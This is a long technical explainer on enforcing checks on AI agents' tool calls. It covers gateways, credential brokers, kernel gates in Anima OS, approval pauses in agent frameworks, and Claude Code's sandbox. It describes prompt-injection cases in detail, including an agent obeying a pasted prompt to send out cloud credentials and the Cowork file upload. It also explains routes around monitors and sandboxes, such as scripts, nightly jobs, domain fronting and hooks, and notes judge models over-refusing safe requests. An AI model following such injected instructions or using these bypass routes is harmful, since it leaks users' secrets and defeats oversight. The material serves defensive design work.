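The middle option protects the shop even if a built-in tool stays on. It puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway and gives it no access to the host machine's files. The refund agent's shell could still try to contact the payment service directly, but the request wouldn't reach it.

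The shop would have to rearrange some legitimate work. Parcel tracking would need a tool on the gateway, with the couriers' addresses on its list of permitted sites. The shell could no longer search order files on the host, so the gateway would need a tool for that too. `issue_refund` couldn't contact the payment service from the agent's machine either, so the gateway would have to use its forwarding mode and send the refund itself. The agent's software also has to reach the company that hosts the model, and the developer would need to make sure this connection couldn't carry requests anywhere else.

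One weakness remains if the payment key is still in the environment. An injected instruction could make the agent read the key through the shell and include it in its reply to the customer. The customer could then send a refund request from another computer, where the shop's network rules don't apply.

### Keys that only the gateway holds

The option that Kodathala ranks strongest removes the key from the agent's machine. The agent refers to each secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway, acting as a credential broker, substitutes the real key only after approving the call. The refund agent's shell might still reach the payment service, but the service would reject a request without the key. The agent also couldn't reveal the key to a customer.

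This works only if the developer removes every copy of the key outside the gateway. At PocketOS, the token that the agent found would still have worked even if a gateway had held its own copy. The policy must also limit what an approved call can do with the key, or the gateway becomes a confused deputy.

Kodathala's ranking makes sense for refunds, which need a key, but less sense for actions that don't. If the shop's agent can read customers' addresses, its shell can send them to an attacker's website without any credential. The network restriction would stop this, but moving the payment key wouldn't. To prevent both improper refunds and leaks, a shop would need both measures, and it should still remove any built-in tool the agent doesn't use.

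A company that runs the service behind a tool can make that service accept connections only from a gateway. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway that verifies the user, supplies the credentials each service expects, and is the only channel through which clients can reach those services. If the shop did this with its own order database, a stray database password on the agent's machine would be useless, because the database would refuse a connection that didn't come from the gateway. The payment company would have to offer a similar restriction before the shop could do the same for refunds.

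### Intercepting the built-in tools

A developer can also try to bring the built-in tools under the check. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) modifies the software library that receives the model's replies. When a reply contains a tool request, the library pauses the agent and sends the request to a gateway, which can allow it, block it or hold it for a person to review. This should catch a request for a built-in shell if it arrives through the modified library, so the model's choice of tool matters less.

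AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a set that its developers assembled, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries that resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, including the request to the gateway. But Yuan and colleagues exclude any tool or API call made outside the modified library. If the gateway allows a shell command that starts a script, the script can contact the payment service without making another tool request. The gateway also looks for known patterns in the text of a request, so it has the same weakness as other text filters on shell commands.

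The library also runs in the same process as the agent. Kodathala argues that a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too, which is why aiAuthZ runs on another machine. A shell that can edit the agent's files might be able to remove the modification.

### When the attacker borrows the user's role

Even if every call goes through aiAuthZ, the signature doesn't protect against an injected instruction to do something the user is allowed to do. Suppose a manager who may approve large refunds asks the agent to work through the day's complaints, and one complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund 400 pounds. The manager's signed message is still the active one, so the agent's refund request carries the manager's role, and the gateway approves it unless a rule on amounts or recipients forbids it.

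Kodathala acknowledges this limit, stating that the signature is decisive only when the gateway identifies the attacker and the active user as different people. If a stranger sends the agent a command, the gateway applies the stranger's permissions, but if the manager's agent reads a stranger's text and follows instructions in it, the gateway applies the manager's. The shop could lower the risk by having the manager's agent handle complaints under a role that can't issue large refunds, and by requiring the manager to approve those refunds separately.

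## Anima OS and operating-system enforcement: a check the agent's program cannot skip

aiAuthZ protects its gate by running it on another machine. An operating system can protect a gate on the same machine, because it already separates programs from one another and from the *kernel*, the part of the system that controls files, devices and the network. A check inside the agent's own process has no such protection, since other code in that process can skip it or change it.

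In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) argue that the platform beneath an agent should intercept and authorize every tool action. They point out that MCP specifies how agents and tools communicate but doesn't guarantee that the tools run safely.

### A raw call that stays in the kernel

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a working gate of this kind that is part of Anima OS, an experimental operating system with about 286,000 lines of Rust code.

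On Anima OS, the agent's software is a WebAssembly program. WebAssembly is a portable code format that web browsers also run. Such a program can use only its own memory. To read a file, contact a website or call a tool, it has to call one of the 18 *host functions* that the operating system provides. Anima OS should refuse to load a program that names any other host function.

In the kernel, `call_tool_raw` runs an MCP tool without a check, and `call_tool` runs the check first. Son made `call_tool_raw` private to the kernel's code, so an agent's program can't call it directly, and the host function for calling tools goes through the check. This follows the design rule closely, because the unchecked function still exists but the agent has no way to reach it.

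The label doesn't restrict the kernel itself. A programmer who later adds a host function could connect it to `call_tool_raw` by mistake, and the Rust compiler would accept the code.

The design also depends on Cranelift, the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code. A bug in Cranelift might let a program escape its memory limits. Son cites past flaws of this type and recommends stronger isolation, such as a separate virtual machine, against attackers who know how to exploit them.

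### Six layers, one of them a language model

The gate applies six checks to each tool call, and a refusal at any of them is final.

| Layer | What it checks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Whether the request is well formed and its arguments fit the tool | 0.10 microseconds |
| Trust tier | Whether an agent with this level of trust may use the tool | 1.15 microseconds |
| Rate limit | Whether the agent is making too many calls | 0.02 microseconds |
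| Pattern filter | Whether the arguments contain phrases or encodings typical of prompt injection | 7.50 microseconds |
| Model-based check | Whether a language model judges the action dangerous | 358 milliseconds |
| Written policy | Whether the call breaks any of 12 rules | 1.83 microseconds |

The trust tier depends on where the agent's program came from. For example, an agent from an unverified source can't run any shell commands. The written rules cover particular cases, such as shell commands that touch the system's password file.

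For the model-based check, the kernel prompts a language model to judge whether the action is dangerous. The kernel then reads the scores that the model assigns to two possible answers, such as "Safe" and "Dangerous", which is faster than generating a written answer. The gate refuses the call if the model's confidence in "Dangerous" is above 0.90. Between 0.70 and 0.90, it logs a warning and lets the call continue.

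The gate refuses every tool call if the model is unavailable, but usually allows a call when the model's judgment is uncertain. An operator can lower the threshold to refuse more of these uncertain calls, at the risk of blocking more legitimate work.

The gate also logs its decisions. Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so changes to old records are detectable. Writing a record takes 0.73 microseconds, which brings the total for everything except the model to 11.3 microseconds. The model therefore accounts for almost all the delay.

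The 358 milliseconds came from running the model under a conventional operating system on the same computer. On Anima OS itself, with a different set of prompts, the model-based check took about 2.6 seconds on average, because the system processes each prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An earlier version of the paper gave 65 milliseconds, which Son now says was the time for a single token, not a whole check.

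The delay matters more when several agents share the machine, because the kernel runs only one model-based check at a time. It can approve about 168 calls a minute if each check takes 358 milliseconds, but could approve about 23 if each took 2.6 seconds.

### From 123 paths to 59

The April 2026 edition claimed that a test had found 123 paths from agents to the system and that every one passed through the gate. Son withdrew this claim in July after rebuilding the test, which now counts 59 paths:

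| Kind of path | Total | Pass through the gate | Need no check | Reach a resource without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

A *system call* is a request that an ordinary program makes directly to the kernel. The paths that need no check either only read descriptive information, such as the list of tools, or touch no protected resource. The six gaps are `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. Son plans to put them behind the gate at a later milestone.

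The gaps may not affect a WebAssembly agent directly, because Son describes such agents as unable to make system calls. They would matter for an agent that ran as an ordinary program or escaped from the WebAssembly sandbox.

The original test checked that each listed path raised the gate's call counter by exactly one. This can show that a known path reaches the gate, but it can't reveal a path missing from the list. Son had limited the original claim to the WebAssembly interface. The new count also includes system calls, which account for all six gaps. A claim that every path is covered therefore means little unless the developer also explains how they compiled the list and which parts of the system they left out.

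The total also depends on how the developer classifies each path. Son explains that the host function `mcp_call_tool` sends tool calls through the gate and that only two others are read-only, but the count lists three read-only functions. This mismatch isn't evidence of another gap, since Son describes `mcp_call_tool` as gated, but readers can't reproduce the total of 43 from the description alone.

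The new test also has limits. It obtained the gate's verdicts on the 20 tools without running the tools. It covers only calls that wait for a result, and it doesn't test whether something the gate has approved, such as the file a path points to, can change before the tool uses it. Son lists such changes among the risks the design doesn't address when several programs run at once.

The July edition is still more useful to a developer than the April one, because anyone who wants to use Anima OS can look up the six names and decide whether their agent could reach them.

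### Coverage and judgment

The path count measures only *coverage*, which is whether calls reach the gate. Son used 101 tool calls, 37 dangerous and 64 harmless, to test *judgment*, which is whether the gate then makes the right decision.

The main result is an F1 score, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of blocked calls that really were dangerous, and *recall* is the share of dangerous calls that the gate blocked. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either quantity is low:

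F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The full gate blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous calls, a recall of 0.811. It also blocked nine harmless calls, so its precision was 30 ÷ 39, or 0.769. Its F1 score was 0.789.

When Son switched off the model-based check, the gate blocked only ten dangerous calls and the score fell to 0.357. Coverage was the same in both runs because every call still reached the gate. Judging by the scores, the gate also blocked nine harmless calls in both runs, so the written rules, not the model, probably caused most of those errors. Removing only the pattern filter made little difference, and the gate caught 31 dangerous calls.

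In one of Son's examples, the model identified a command to fill the main disk with zeros as destructive, although the pattern filter missed it. In another, the model allowed a command that would have taken a website down by renaming every file in its folder so that the files became hidden. The command looked like routine tidying to anyone who didn't know what the folder was for.

Son wrote and labelled the 101 calls, and no outside attackers have tried to defeat the gate, so the score may not hold elsewhere. On another set of 260 requests, the full gate scored 0.980. But Son also tested the model-based check alone on XSTest, a public set of prompts that includes 250 safe ones, many worded to resemble harmful requests. Three models wrongly flagged between 52 and 86 percent of the safe prompts, and the worst was Qwen2.5-7B, the Anima OS default. XSTest contains chatbot questions rather than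 tool calls, but the result suggests that an agent doing unusual but legitimate work could have many of its calls refused.

For the refund shop, good coverage would mean that calls to both `issue_refund` and the web-request tool reached the gate. The gate would still have to recognize a refund inside a web request. A language model might reasonably classify a refund of 400 pounds as safe, since the only problem is that it exceeds the shop's own limit. A fixed rule like the one in `issue_refund` is a better way to enforce that limit.

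Son concludes from the fall in the F1 score that judgments about meaning belong in the kernel. The experiment doesn't support this, because both versions of the gate ran in the kernel. It shows that a model makes better decisions than these particular rules, and a model in a separate process might make the same decisions. The reason to put the check in the kernel is that the agent can't avoid or alter it there.

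One reason to keep the model out of the check is that Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to test completely, and nobody can test a seven-billion-parameter language model on every input. The judge is also the same model the agent uses, so text that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too.

### A pause that doesn't stop the other actions

A gate that requires a person's approval also has to hold the action until the person answers. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether popular agent frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for building agents) do this reliably.

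Khan tested approval before an action, rejection, resuming after a pause, cancellation and timeouts. Most of the tests used no language model. Each was a small workflow in which an "action" added a line to a log, so Khan could see exactly when and how often the action happened.

| Framework and version | Action ran during an approval pause | Action ran twice after resuming | Action ran after cancellation | Action ran despite a timeout |
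|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No such control | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI requests a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. Unlike the other timeouts, its timeout kept the caller waiting until the tool had finished and only then reported that time had run out.

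The failure during an approval pause happens when a framework runs several actions in parallel. Suppose the shop's agent asks a manager to approve closing a customer's account and, in the same turn, requests a 40-pound refund. The framework pauses the branch that is waiting for the manager, but the refund runs in another branch, so the money has already gone if the manager then rejects the closure.

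In terms of the path condition, the refund has a path that doesn't include the approval. Khan confirmed this with 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same parallel step as the approval ran during the pause, and all 363 actions that came after the approval waited for the decision. A LangGraph developer can therefore protect the refund by placing it after the approval.

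Khan argues that people expect a pause to stop more than one branch of a workflow. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which sounds like the whole workflow. He leaves it to each framework's maintainers to decide whether stopping only one branch is a bug, because either way a manager who relies on the pause may reject an action that has already happened.

The repeated actions have another cause, which is that LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from the beginning after a pause. If that step takes a payment and then asks for approval, the customer pays twice. Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK avoid this by saving the results of finished work.

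Cancellation often failed when a tool ran on a worker thread, a separate strand of work within the program. The framework reported that the run had stopped, but the tool continued and its action took effect later. The OpenAI SDK handles the related timeout problem well by not allowing a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt.

### How often models trigger the problem

Khan then connected four language models to a LangGraph workflow with an approval step on one branch and a consequential action on another. Each model did three tasks 100 times. The action ran during the approval pause in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. The total was 215 of 1,200 runs.

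The failure occurred every time a model requested the consequential action together with another call, as the workflow's layout would suggest. The models' failure rates therefore differ only because some models combined the two more often than others. Khan chose the three tasks because they tended to produce such combinations, so the overall rate of 18 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use.

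How often the problem arises depends heavily on the task. On a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly gathered information first and acted in later turns. None of the 71 batches of calls that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put several consequential actions together in nine batches. When a task called for two separate actions, such as releasing software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

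Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly about repeated actions or several approvals at once. None described an action that ran while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. The evidence for that failure comes from experiments, though users may not have noticed when it happened to them.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan built a separate program called SoundGate to correct these failures. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it submits the action to SoundGate and waits for permission. SoundGate holds actions that need approval and continues to block any that are rejected. It also blocks actions that it has already released once or that come from a cancelled run. If SoundGate is unreachable, the tool must not act.

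SoundGate needs a stable name for each action to recognize a repeat. The shop might use "refund" followed by the order number. If the tool's code generated a new name at each attempt, SoundGate would treat a repeated refund as a new one. If two different refunds on the same order shared a name, SoundGate would wrongly refuse the later one.

With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs let an action through during the pause. In a separate test on 20 customer-service tasks, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes after automatic approval, with a typical delay of about one millisecond per change. These results apply only to actions that a tool submits to SoundGate. The frameworks still run their branches in parallel, and a tool that never contacts SoundGate can still act during the pause.

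### From wrappers to kernel hooks

Khan compares several ways to make sure that every action reaches the gate:

| Remedy | How it works | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper discipline | Developers add a call to the gate around each tool | Any tool they forget to wrap |
| Code checker | A program searches the source code for direct calls to listed tools | Calls the program chooses while running, and code inside outside libraries |
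| Network namespace | Linux gives the tool's process a private network on which it can reach only the gate | Files, messages between local programs, and shared memory |
| Kernel hooks | Small programs in the Linux kernel refuse network connections to anything but the gate | Files, messages between local programs, and shared memory |
| System-call filter | The kernel refuses file writes, local connections and shared memory | Any channel that the filter's author leaves open |

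Khan prefers kernel hooks where the system supports them, because they don't require a separate network for each tool. His next choice is a network namespace, for tools that can work with no other network access. He recommends relying on wrappers and the code checker only where the operating system can't enforce the restriction. The system-call filter complements the two network measures by covering effects they miss.

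The wrapper takes only 22 lines of Python, but somebody has to find every tool that needs it. If they miss one, its actions go through with no error. With a network namespace or kernel hooks, the forgotten tool can't connect to the outside service and produces an error, so the developer will probably find the mistake the first time anyone uses the tool.

Khan tested both network measures. All five Python frameworks passed their SoundGate tests inside a network namespace, where the kernel also blocked an outside connection from an unwrapped tool. The kernel hooks refused connections and single messages to other addresses over both IPv4 and IPv6.

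Even with restricted network access, the shop's shell could write a refund instruction to a file that a nightly job reads and sends on. The job runs as a different process, so the restriction doesn't apply to it. The same problem arises if the shell can message another local program that has network access.

A system-call filter can close those routes. In Khan's test, an unrestricted tool could write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory, and the filter blocked all three. But the filter can't distinguish one folder from another, so it also blocks useful file writes. For tools that need to save files, Khan uses Landlock, a Linux feature that permits writing only in chosen folders. In a test, Landlock allowed a write to the tool's own folder and blocked writes to two locations outside it.

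Strict network limits also block approved actions, because SoundGate only gives permission and the tool then performs the action itself. A working system would need another program to perform approved actions, like aiAuthZ's gateway in forwarding mode. Khan's tests used local, harmless effects, so they could pass without such a program.

All the operating-system measures in Khan's comparison work only on Linux. They also assume that the tool can't gain administrator rights or exploit a flaw in the kernel, since either could let it remove the restrictions. Anima OS makes a similar assumption about its own kernel, but Khan's approach puts less in the kernel. The Linux kernel only limits where a process can send or write data, and a small separate program decides which actions to release.

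## Claude Code's sandbox: keeping the shell and removing what it can reach

A developer can apply kernel restrictions like the ones Khan tested to a shell as well as to a narrow tool. This matters most for coding agents, which can do little without a shell. To fix a bug, an agent has to search the code, install the libraries it depends on, run the tests and save the result. Every project uses different programs for these jobs, so nobody could write a narrow tool for each one. But an agent can also use a shell to bypass most of the checks described so far.

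Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps the shell. Anthropic instead restricts the files, websites and credentials that a shell command can reach.

### Why a list of forbidden commands fails

Banning dangerous commands, such as those that delete or upload files, would be simpler, but it would mean judging commands by their text, which was the weakness of the shell filter in the refund shop. In a coding project, it is often even harder to tell from the text what a command will do. `npm install` downloads a project's JavaScript libraries, which can include scripts that run during installation. `pytest` runs whatever the project's test files contain, and the agent may have just written those files.

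People who review commands have the same difficulty. Arrange Act Assert, a developer's blog, describes an attack built from ordinary steps: a boring-looking project, normal setup instructions, a command that fails, and a recovery step that downloads the harmful code. A reviewer who judged each command separately could easily approve them all.

Even a cleverer checker can't always determine whether a command would ever contact the payment service. Suppose it could. Take any program *P*, and write a command that runs *P* without network access and then contacts the payment service. The command contacts the service only if *P* finishes, so the checker could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. A checker could still be safe by refusing every command it couldn't analyse, but it would then refuse much of a coding agent's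 normal work.

An operating system allows or refuses a file or network connection when a running program tries to open it, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. The program's language and the way it put the address together make no difference.

### Vercel's case for a shell

Some developers want to give agents a shell even for work that narrow tools could do. The web-hosting company Vercel has an internal agent, d0, that answers employees' questions about company data by writing SQL. In Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools*, from December 2025, the company describes replacing 17 tools with two, one that runs shell commands and one that runs SQL. It then compared the old and new versions on five queries:

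| Measure | 17 tools | Shell and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |

Vercel reported these figures itself, and the whole difference in success comes from one query. Vercel says the old version took 100 steps on the query it failed, which alone would bring the average over five queries to at least 20, so the reported average of 12 presumably leaves that query out.

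Vercel's explanation is still plausible. Its engineers had built tools to protect the model from complexity that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, could handle, and they had to adjust those tools whenever the model changed. This is a fair objection to narrow tools in general, because each one reflects its developer's guess about how the model should work.

But most of the tools Vercel removed were meant to help the model write a query, for example by searching the database's structure or checking syntax, rather than to prevent harm. The new shell runs in a separate sandbox that holds copies of the files describing the data, and Vercel says the agent queries the company's data warehouse through a read-only schema. Vercel therefore gave the model more freedom in how it works while limiting what it can change. The SQL tool is as broad as the shop's `run_query`, so it is acceptable only if everyone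 who can question the agent is allowed to see all the data it can read.

*Testing if "bash is all you need"*, a later test by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust, was less favourable to the shell. It concludes that SQL is still the most direct way to query well-structured data and uses fewer tokens, while a shell is more flexible for exploring files and checking results.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

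Claude Code originally relied on its users to catch dangerous commands. It could read files and run a few harmless commands without asking, but it needed permission to change a file or run any other command. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93 percent of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, an effect called *approval fatigue*.

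The 93 percent approval rate helps explain how fatigue develops. When nearly every request is harmless, reading each one takes time and rarely changes the answer, so people get into the habit of clicking "approve". They are then likely to approve a harmful request too, especially if it resembles the previous fifty. The rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved those too.

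Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part or how it made the comparison, and fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less harm. The remaining prompts should be more useful, though, because many of them concern access to something outside the sandbox, such as a new website. It is easier to decide whether a site is trustworthy than to work out everything a long command might do.

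Experienced users had already found another way to supervise the agent. Anthropic found that they approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Supervising by interruption depends on the user noticing a problem in time, which becomes harder as commands get longer and people run several agents at once.

Anthropic also offers an auto mode, in which a model-based classifier handles many approvals. The classifier blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of "overeager" actions. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why users might still prefer auto mode to a sandbox, calling sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

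### Limits on files and websites

On a user's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or bubblewrap, a Linux program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the limits also apply to every program a command starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another script.

By default, commands can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added. They can reach the internet only through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards their requests. The proxy checks the name of each requested site against a list of approved sites, and Claude Code asks the user about any site that isn't on the list.

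Anthropic stresses that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an attacker could make the agent read a login key and send it off the machine. Without file limits, the agent could change a startup file or another program, and the changed code would later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

The sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost any file on the computer, so it could read a stray token like the one at PocketOS, but it could use the token only at a site the proxy allows. A user can block reading of the whole home folder except the project. Keys in environment variables need separate protection because, according to the third-party guide *Claude Code Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands inherit those variables by default. The guide describes a newer setting that gives commands a stand-in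 value and has the proxy add the real key. The shop would need a setting like this for its payment key.

In a February 2026 security exercise, Anthropic tested what can happen without these limits. A participant emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request gave little cause for suspicion because it came from Claude's own user.

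Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's files and network would reliably stop this attack. The sandbox's default settings still let a command read the credentials, so only the network limit could keep them from being sent out. If the employee approved the attacker's address when Claude Code asked, the attacker would get the credentials.

### One push through the git proxy

Developers can also run Claude Code on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a separate operating system. The agent can do almost anything on that machine, but it has to upload its work to GitHub, a website that stores software projects, and that requires the user's credential.

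Suppose the shop's developer asks Claude to fix a rounding error in `issue_refund`. Claude works on a *branch*, a separate line of changes, named `fix-rounding`. Uploading those changes is called a *push*, and it happens as follows:

1. Claude edits the file, runs the tests and enters the command `git push`.
2. The git program on the virtual machine sends the changes to Anthropic's git proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose.
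3. The proxy verifies the limited credential.
4. The proxy checks that the push is going to the right project and to the session's current branch.
5. The proxy replaces the limited credential with the user's real GitHub credential and forwards the push.
6. GitHub accepts the push as it would any other from that user.

The proxy is a credential broker that also acts as a gate. If a hidden instruction in a project file led Claude to push to `main`, the branch the shop's live software comes from, the proxy would refuse the push at step 4. Claude could try again with a different program, but the virtual machine has no GitHub credential that would let Claude bypass the proxy.

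The user can accidentally reopen the unchecked route. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a user who needs GitHub's command-line program can usually leave the GitHub token unset. The token variable then contains only the text `proxy-injected`, and the proxy adds the real credential to outgoing requests. But if the user enters their own token, perhaps to get an old script working, it goes into the virtual machine unchanged, where any command can read it.

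Users who install Anthropic's GitHub app can select which projects it covers, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that this doesn't stop a session from accessing any project the connected GitHub account can see. Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web* describes selecting four projects and still being able to start sessions on others. The proxy restricts GitHub API requests to the projects attached to a session, but a team that wants to keep a project out of Claude Code entirely has to restrict the connected accounts' access on GitHub.

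### Two other ways to use a key without holding it

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, has a simpler broker for local agents. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's computer that intercepts the agent's web requests, adds the matching key and forwards them. The sandbox contains only a stand-in value, so the agent can't reveal the key, but it can still spend money with it. That may be acceptable for a key that pays for use of a language model, where the main risk is a large bill, but not for the shop's payment key.

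Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, go further by limiting each use of a key in advance. The agent can't simply send a web request and have the key added. It has to do the following:

1. The agent opens a session with a broker on the same computer. The broker learns from the operating system which process is calling, so the agent can't claim to be another program.
2. The agent asks to use a key for one kind of action, such as sending data to a particular address on a particular site.
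3. If the policy allows this, the broker returns a *handle*, a reference that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls.
4. The agent sends the handle with the contents of its request, plus a sequence number, a random number and the time. The broker uses these to reject copies of earlier calls.
5. The broker checks the address and the form of the contents, adds the key, sends the request and removes any credentials from the reply.

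The broker handles remote logins more strictly. It runs the remote command itself from an approved template, and only after confirming that it has reached the right machine. The agent never gets a connection it could use for something else.

With CapSeal, the shop could issue a handle that permits only refund requests containing an order number and an amount. A form that only required the amount to be a number would not enforce the 50-pound limit.

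The paper's abstract describes only an evaluation plan, but the paper also reports results. Jin and colleagues used scripted prompts to try to make agents reveal a key for a web service. The key leaked in every trial with two systems that gave it directly to the agent, and in none with CapSeal. This confirms that the broker did not pass the key to the agent, but the lack of leaks is unsurprising because an agent can hardly reveal a key it never had.

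In the other security tests, no system leaked a key for remote logins or used a credential at an unauthorized address or for an unauthorized command. CapSeal's most useful addition is its control over how an agent uses a key, but the systems without that control did just as well in these tests. Harder attacks might show a difference. CapSeal added little delay, about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a remote command, and all the legitimate requests succeeded.

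A developer could also remove the agent's ability to send its own requests. The model would still write programs, but they would run without network access and could call only functions the developer supplied, much as agents on Anima OS can call only its host functions. The developer's functions would hold the keys. This would suit the shop, where the useful actions are few and known in advance. It would be harder to do for a coding agent that has to install unfamiliar libraries and run their scripts.

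### Leaks through an approved site

Keeping keys out of the sandbox doesn't protect the other data in it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved sites, including Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. Anthropic describes an attack that an outside party reported. The attacker placed a file in the user's folder with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude read the user's other files and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was approved.

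Anthropic repaired this flaw by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy forwards a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries that machine's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works there. Anthropic now treats approval of a site as permission to use every function the site offers.

Cloud sessions of Claude Code may have a similar weakness. Their default list of approved sites is long because projects download libraries from many places. It includes every address ending in `amazonaws.com` or `googleapis.com`, as well as the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket. Anyone can rent storage or open an account with these companies, so an attacker could supply their own address or key, as in the Cowork attack. Anthropic also filters the traffic for malicious requests, which might catch some attempts. A team with sensitive code could approve only the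 sites its project needs.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's API when network access is off, and that data may leave the virtual machine this way. Any connectors the user has enabled, such as a link to a company's chat or document system, also keep working, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers rather than the session's network. An agent with a connector that allows posting to a chat channel could post private code there.

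On a user's own computer, the proxy normally checks only the site name a program gives when it connects and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic points out that a program might exploit this through *domain fronting*, in which it gives the name of an approved site but asks for a different site on the same hosting network in the encrypted part of the request. An organization can prevent this by installing its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, though that proxy could then read everything the agent sends.

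The sandbox greatly reduces the number of places an agent hijacked by prompt injection can reach, but the agent can still misuse the places that remain. Anthropic therefore overstated the protection when it wrote in October 2025 that sandboxing ensures a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated".

### Harmful requests that the rules permit

The git proxy checks where a push is going, but not the code in it. An injected instruction could make Claude remove the 50-pound limit from `issue_refund` and push the change to `fix-rounding`, the correct branch. The shop would then depend on a person noticing the missing limit before merging the change into `main`.

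Posting a comment on GitHub can also be dangerous. Claude Code has an optional feature that responds when reviewers comment on its changes or automated tests fail. The feature can post replies from the user's GitHub account. Some projects have software that deploys new servers when an authorized user posts a certain comment, so a reply could trigger a deployment. Anthropic advises users to consider switching the feature off for such projects. In terms of the path condition, the comment tool leads to the servers through a program outside the sandbox.

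Podala Narasimha (2026) discusses the same limit in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, which presents a design for agents that manage servers. Rules can forbid actions already known to be harmful, but they can't ensure that a permitted action is wise. He recommends that agents propose changes for a person to review instead of making them directly, and acknowledges that this causes delays and brings back approval fatigue. The paper contains no measurements, so it gives no estimate of how many bad proposals reviewers would catch. For code, a reviewer can at least see the finished change and run the tests, which is more than a permission prompt offers.

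### Commands and tools outside the sandbox

Several of Claude Code's default settings favour finishing the work over strict isolation:

| Situation | Default behaviour | Stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't start | Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it | Set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` |
| A command fails because of the sandbox | Claude may ask the user to let it run outside | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` |
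| The user has excluded a program from the sandbox | The program runs outside | Keep the list of exclusions empty |
| Claude uses its file tools or controls the desktop | The permission system applies, not the sandbox | Run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine |

The first default fails open, so a developer who moves to a new Linux computer without bubblewrap could overlook one warning and work for weeks without the sandbox. Asking to run a failed command outside the sandbox is safer because a person has to agree, but that person may be tired of prompts by then. Exclusions can also be hard to avoid. The container software Docker, for example, doesn't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests excluding it, but a program that can control Docker may be able to take over the whole machine.

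A sandbox also can't contain code that runs before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic describes the simplest one, in which an attacker adds a settings file containing a *hook*, a command that Claude Code runs automatically. A developer who opened the project just to review it would have run the attacker's command. The model didn't request that command, so a check on the model's tool calls wouldn't have caught it. Claude Code now waits for the user to trust the folder before it processes such files.

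Anthropic notes that well-tested isolation software held up across its products, while parts it wrote itself failed, including the proxy in the Cowork attack. This is one company's account of a few incidents, but it is a good reason to build a sandbox from established components and focus testing on the new code around them.

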